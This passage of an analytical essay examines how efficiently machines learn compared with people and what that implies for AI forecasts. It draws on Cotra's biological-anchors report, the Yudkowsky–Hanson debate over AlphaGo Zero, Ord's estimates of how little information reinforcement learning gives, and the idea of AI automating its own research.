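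Her estimate of the computation needed also looks reasonable. She thought that training a model to learn new games as quickly as a person would take about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. GPT-3 had used roughly 10²³. If the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year from there, the rate in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), they reached her figure around 2024. This is a loose check, because developers may not have trained their models in the way she imagined.

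The first premise is therefore false for some short tasks. Its defenders can answer that this kind of learning doesn't last. In Learn2Play Bench, Kimi K3 hardly improved without a record of its earlier attempts. Systems that keep what they learn by changing their weights still need far more play than people do. The premise remains plausible for skills that take people months or years to learn.

The second premise was always doubtful, because a system whose training had covered thousands of jobs in advance could be competent at them without learning any of them quickly.

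### The brain proves that better learning is possible

1. People learn from far less experience than machines.
2. They do so mainly because they have a better general way of learning, and not because they inherit the relevant knowledge.
3. A machine could learn in the same way.
4. One discovery could supply most of what is missing.

On these premises, machines could improve suddenly. Sutskever defends the first three. He accepts that evolution may have prepared people for seeing and moving, but argues that mathematics and programming are too recent for that. He infers that people "might have just better machine learning, period", and says their existence proves that such learning is possible. He says he has opinions about the missing principle but can't discuss them freely. He adds that neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which could be an obstacle.

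His argument rules out inherited knowledge of algebra, but not inherited general assumptions like those that helped EMPA learn most of its games about as efficiently as people.

The fourth premise has the least support. EfficientZero combined three changes, and its result came only slightly earlier than Dorner's Atari trend predicted. KataGo's efficiency gains also came from several techniques. Results can still jump without one big discovery, as they did when the best score on the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months.

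*Brain Efficiency* raises the different objection that if the brain is already close to the physical limits of computing, a machine that matches it will have little room for rapid improvement afterwards. That may be right about energy and hardware, but it doesn't limit how suddenly machines could catch up with people. And a brain that wastes no energy could still learn less from a game of Go than the best possible learner would.

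### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson had long disagreed about "foom", a scenario in which one AI system improves so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world. Yudkowsky expected a few general ideas about how to build a mind to matter most. Hanson expected progress to depend on a lot of accumulated knowledge and on many specialised parts from different companies.

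Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate. The program was simpler than its predecessor, with one network instead of two. Discarding centuries of human knowledge of Go made it play better. A single laboratory built it without a market of suppliers. In about two years, computer Go had gone from never threatening a professional to being far beyond human players, without any program improving its own design. Yudkowsky admitted he would have lost money betting against progress that fast.

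Hanson replied that an AI economy could well grow faster than today's, but he doubted one small system could outgrow everyone else across tasks as varied as the whole economy. Computer scientists have long had simple tools that beat people, such as methods for sorting lists and fitting lines to data, and AlphaGo Zero added one more. Most useful software combines many such tools in complicated ways, and managing the complexity is the hard part. He estimated that at past rates of progress, averaged over all fields, human-level AI might take centuries. In an earlier post on Overcoming Bias, he argued that most of the value of innovation comes from many small gains, because large ones are rare.

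One participant in the discussion found Hanson more convincing, but said they would change their mind if AI systems became more capable over many years without becoming more complex. Language models have come close to doing this. Daniel Kokotajlo later commented on Yudkowsky's essay that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a simple standard design with a lot of computing beat more specialised programs. Hanson's forecast of centuries now looks much too long, and he seems to have underestimated how far one general method could go.

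Yudkowsky's other points have held up less well. Language models learn from human writing, so they depend on accumulated human knowledge, which AlphaGo Zero did not use. DeepMind's lead in Go did not last, because Facebook and groups of volunteers reproduced its method within a few years. In 2026 the top score on ARC-AGI-3 passed from Anthropic's Opus 5 to OpenAI's Astra in about two months. General progress has been fast so far, but no single system has advanced far beyond the rest of the world.

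Yudkowsky later wrote that general systems had needed even less complexity than he had argued. He thought this made it more plausible that AI would spend some time at interesting levels short of superintelligence, because computing power alone could bring it to those levels before it began improving itself.

### Copies share the cost of learning

1. Copying a trained network costs almost nothing.
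2. Each copy has everything that the original learned.
3. The cost that matters is the cost per working copy.

A large gap in experience then matters much less. If a network needs N units of experience in training, c copies use it, and each copy needs another n units to learn its own job, the experience per copy is

N/c + n.

If 98 copies of AlphaGo Zero split its 4.9 million games equally, each would play 50,000, which is Lee Sedol's estimated total. With a million copies, each would play about five.

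Two participants in an online forum disagreed about how to do this accounting for Go. One wanted the human side to include everyone who never reaches the required level, with a multiplier of 1.4 billion, apparently for the population of a whole country. The other objected that people produce Go professionals as a sideline, and that even the professionals cook, pay taxes and watch television. This second person also wanted the machine's side to include the experiments its designers ran to choose its settings. The first replied that nobody had asked whether Lee could see in three dimensions, and that the experiments are done only once. This person estimated that they typically take 10 to 100 times as much computing as the final run, but said that the computing per year of use shrinks towards zero, while each human generation has to start again.

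The multiplier of 1.4 billion is hard to defend, because most of those people never tried to become Go professionals and did other useful things instead. But it is sound to spread the games used in development across all copies of the system, since they only have to be played once. If the experiments had used 100 times as many games as AlphaGo Zero's final run, 9,800 copies would be enough to bring the average per copy down to Lee's 50,000 games.

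The weakness of the argument is n, the experience each copy needs for its own job. Copies can share the training that covers what all the jobs have in common, but adding copies does not reduce n. Suppose training takes 10 billion hours of experience and a million copies share it, which is 10,000 hours each. If each copy then needs 2,000 hours to learn how a particular company works, the total per copy will stay above 2,000 hours however many copies there are, while a new employee needs only 100.

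Patel answers that copies of one model could work in every kind of job at once and merge what they learn, which people can't do. He thinks such a model could become superintelligent in effect without improving its learning method. Sutskever agrees that rapid economic growth is possible in this case but thinks its speed is hard to predict, because the world is large and different parts of it move at different speeds. Pooling skills would help least where each company works differently from the others.

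The 2026 evidence strengthens the case for copying where n, the experience each copy adds, is small. When a model finishes an unfamiliar game in fewer actions than a typical person, each copy adds very little experience. The evidence doesn't show that n is small for a job that takes months to learn.

### A steady trend would give the gap an end date

1. Sample efficiency improves at a steady rate.
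2. The rate measured on benchmarks also applies to general tasks.
3. We know how large the remaining gap is.

Anyone who accepts these premises can calculate when machines will learn as efficiently as people. In Dorner's Atari trend, the best-known measurement of the rate, efficiency doubles every 10 to 18 months. At that rate, closing the 150,000-fold gap between a language model's training text and a teenager's would take about 17 doublings, or 14 to 26 years. Closing the twofold gap in basic grammar would take one doubling, or 10 to 18 months. Both comparisons involve networks that learn English, so the date depends mostly on which one the forecaster chooses.

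The rate of progress is not fixed either. Astral Codex Ten reports that the apparent speed of progress in training methods varies about tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, and hard ones. Dorner's trend held for a while in Atari, so a forecaster can still argue that a rough trend is better than none. But Dorner's trend could not have predicted the sharp rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores, because the models responsible learn differently from the Atari agents he studied. The 2026 results therefore weaken the second premise in particular.

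### Slow feedback makes experience the limit

1. Many valuable tasks show whether a decision was good only after a long time.
2. Each result contains little information.
3. More computing can't make the results arrive sooner.

On this view, the need for experience will limit progress even if computing is plentiful. In 2017, Yudkowsky suggested that Hanson's side might fall back on a version of this view, claiming that the real world contains many facts that are slow to learn.

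The philosopher Toby Ord quantifies the second premise for language models in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. During pretraining, a model predicts the next token and then sees the right answer. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. The figure falls to about 11 because some tokens are much more common than others. A well-trained model can guess so much from the context that each token gives it only about 3 bits of new information.

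In reinforcement learning on a task that the model either passes or fails, the model may write thousands of tokens before it gets one result, worth at most one bit. Ord uses these figures:

| Training | Tokens before feedback | New information per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1 | about 3 bits |
| Reinforcement learning on long reasoning problems | over 10,000 | under 0.0001 bits |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks that take a person over an hour | about 1 million | under 0.000001 bits |

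He summarises the loss as a 1,000- to 1,000,000-fold reduction in information per hour of training. At one bit per million tokens, a model would have to write at least 8 trillion tokens to get one megabyte of information from its results. Llama 3's pretraining used about 15 trillion tokens.

Ord cautions that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that it may learn less in either kind of training. Scores for partial success can supply more than one bit. Some bits are also more useful than others. Knowing that a solution works, for example, is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website.

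Ord thinks reinforcement learning succeeds despite all this because it teaches a narrow skill deeply. DeepMind had hoped that its Atari system would use what it learned in one game to learn others, but training on one game usually interfered with learning the next. This interference is also a reason to doubt that copies of a model could easily pool skills from different jobs. Ord expects models to improve on the tasks their developers choose, with fewer unplanned gains elsewhere. The private ARC-AGI-3 games are some evidence against his view, since Astra did well on games it had not seen, although it may have practised on similar ones.

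Sutskever suggests one remedy, a value function, which estimates how well a task is going while it is still under way. A chess player who loses a piece doesn't have to finish the game to know something went wrong. If a model decides after a thousand steps that an approach is hopeless, it can learn from that at once. Patel pointed out that DeepSeek's researchers had found such estimates hard to learn for long chains of reasoning, and Sutskever replied that deep learning should be able to learn them. AlphaGo Zero is a good precedent because its search gave it a target for each move, but that search relied on an exact copy of the game's rules, and a model running a business has no equivalent.

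A value function can't give a model facts it has no way of knowing yet. It also speeds up learning without making anything new possible, as Sutskever himself says.

Ord's figures don't establish the third premise. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, a developer with more computing can generate more attempts. A low yield per token then makes training expensive, so computing is still the limit. Ord finds in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that it takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from using 100 times as much computing when the model answers. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that this finding rests on little data and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast.

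Experience limits a learner's progress only where the learner has to wait for real-world results. If each business decision takes a month to succeed or fail, a learner making one at a time gets at most 12 bits a year from the outcomes. Ten thousand copies working in similar businesses could collect 120,000 bits a year, or about 15 kilobytes, but none of them could see a result before the month was over. The progress of 2026 came mostly on tasks with quick, checkable results, so it is weak evidence about tasks with slow ones. The argument that experience limits progress is strongest for physical work and long projects, and weak for mathematics, programming and games.

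### How biological anchors put a price on feedback delay

Cotra's report contains the most detailed attempt to calculate what slow feedback would cost. She wanted to know when anyone could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. Her "biological anchors" are quantities from biology, such as the computing done by a human brain, that she used to guess how large the model would have to be. For the versions based on neural networks,

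training computing = F × H × K · P^α.

F is the number of arithmetic operations the model performs per second when it runs at human speed. P is the number of adjustable parameters, and K · P^α is the number of samples needed to train them. K is about 1,700, and α is about 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about 6.3 times as many samples. H is the effective horizon, the number of seconds of experience in each sample. Epoch AI describes it as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the system makes it better or worse.

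Cotra's model for learning video games has 3 billion parameters and performs 10¹¹ operations per second, which puts it somewhere between a bee and a mouse. It needs

1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 65 billion samples.

If each sample lasts one second, training takes 65 billion × 10¹¹, or 6.5 × 10²¹, operations. If each lasts a day, the same number of samples takes 86,400 times as many operations. The costs in the table use her price of 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, which she considered optimistic for 2020.

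| Feedback after | Operations | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.5 × 10²¹ | $65,000 |
| 1 hour | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | $230 million |
| 1 day | 5.6 × 10²⁶ | $5.6 billion |
| 1 year | 2 × 10²⁹ | $2 trillion |

(Cotra's text uses 10¹¹ as the number of parameters in this calculation, but her answer for one hour matches 3 billion.)

Her central guess for a transformative model was about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters and 10¹⁶ operations per second. Training it would take 6.5 × 10³⁰ operations even with feedback every second. She considered feedback horizons from one second to several years plausible, and called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. The argument for long horizons was that evolution selected animals for fast learning over whole generations, so telling which of two similar models learns better might take months or years of experience.

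She also saw several ways to shorten the horizon. People can reward a step that usually leads to good results without waiting for those results. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and combine them. The part of a task with slow feedback may also be simple enough to need few samples. If one sample in a thousand takes 10,000 steps and the rest take one step each, the average is about 11 steps. OpenAI's Dota 2 program played very well with a horizon of about two minutes, much shorter than a match.

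### Criticisms, and what happened to the forecast

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch, tentatively concludes that the multiplier is of little use for forecasting. Balancing a pole gives feedback in less than a second, while running a company may take years to do so, so the formula implies that learning to run a company takes up to 100 million times as much training. But nobody learns to run a company only from its final results. A developer can train a model mostly on short tasks and use a few long ones at the end. Multiplying all the training by the longest delay would then give far too high an estimate. The horizon is also hard to measure, and even leading laboratories have made mistakes in the kind of experiments required.

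The handwritten-digit experiment by Hilton and colleagues supports the same conclusion. The number of samples needed was a fixed amount plus an amount that grew with the horizon. If a task needs a million samples regardless of delay and 10 more for each second of delay, increasing the delay from a second to a day less than doubles the total. The experiment left out the added difficulty of rare rewards, so real tasks could need more samples than this.

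Cotra's central date for transformative AI was around 2050. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) places her report among the forecasts that later models built on. Astral Codex Ten argues that the date is now implausible, mainly because she underestimated how quickly training methods would improve. She expected them to make computing about 30% more effective each year, while the later estimate is 200%. She had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computing needed to match an older network halved every 16 months, and then assumed slower progress for a transformative model. She said she had spent the least time on this part.

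Together with smaller errors, this meant that effective computing (actual computing multiplied by the gains from better methods) grew about 10.7-fold a year rather than 3.6-fold. Over six years, the first rate gives a 1.5 million-fold increase and the second about a 2,200-fold increase. Putting the newer figures into a successor to Cotra's model moves its date for general AI from 2043 to 2030. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the growth rate, but nobody can yet check whether 2030 is right.

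The growth rate also changes how much feedback delay matters. A factor of 86,400, the number of seconds in a day, takes almost nine years to make up at 3.6-fold growth a year and less than five at 10.7-fold. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the choice of horizon mattered little compared with the error in the growth rate. That is fair for a delay of a day, but lengthening the delay from a second to a year still adds more than seven years at the faster rate.

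Other critics were partly right. Yudkowsky expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant, but according to Astral Codex Ten, no change that large had happened by early 2026. He was probably right, though, that 2050 was too late. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that an elaborate model depended on a few weakly supported guesses, such as the one about progress in training methods. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research noted that Cotra had used single values for such rates where she should have used ranges, which made the forecast too confident.

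### Learning tasks faster and improving learning faster

A system that needs fewer samples to learn a new task doesn't necessarily speed up research on how systems learn. The evidence from unfamiliar games is only about learning tasks. Yudkowsky used Go to argue that abilities can rise quickly without self-improvement, and most of the growth in Cotra's forecast likewise comes from people buying more computing power and finding better methods.

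Research on learning also has slow feedback, because testing an idea requires training a system. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, half spent thinking and programming and half waiting for training runs. A system that does the first half ten times as fast would finish the project in five and a half weeks, which is less than twice as fast. Small trial runs would shorten the wait, but Korkmaz's Atari results show that they can lead researchers to pick the wrong algorithm.

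Sutskever thinks good ideas need less computing than people assume. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that made neural networks popular, trained on two graphics processors, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel replied that transformers became the standard only after other researchers had tested them with much more computing. Both can be right, because finding an idea can take less computing than showing that it works at full scale.

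A system that learned to do research from few examples would combine the two kinds of progress. It would learn more from each training run and so need fewer. Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of Cotra's model added the automation of AI research, which moved its central date from 2053 to 2043. In a small early example, the automated research system behind the leading 2026 entry in the BabyLM Challenge's 10-million-word track improved how another model learns, although the entry's lead was narrow.
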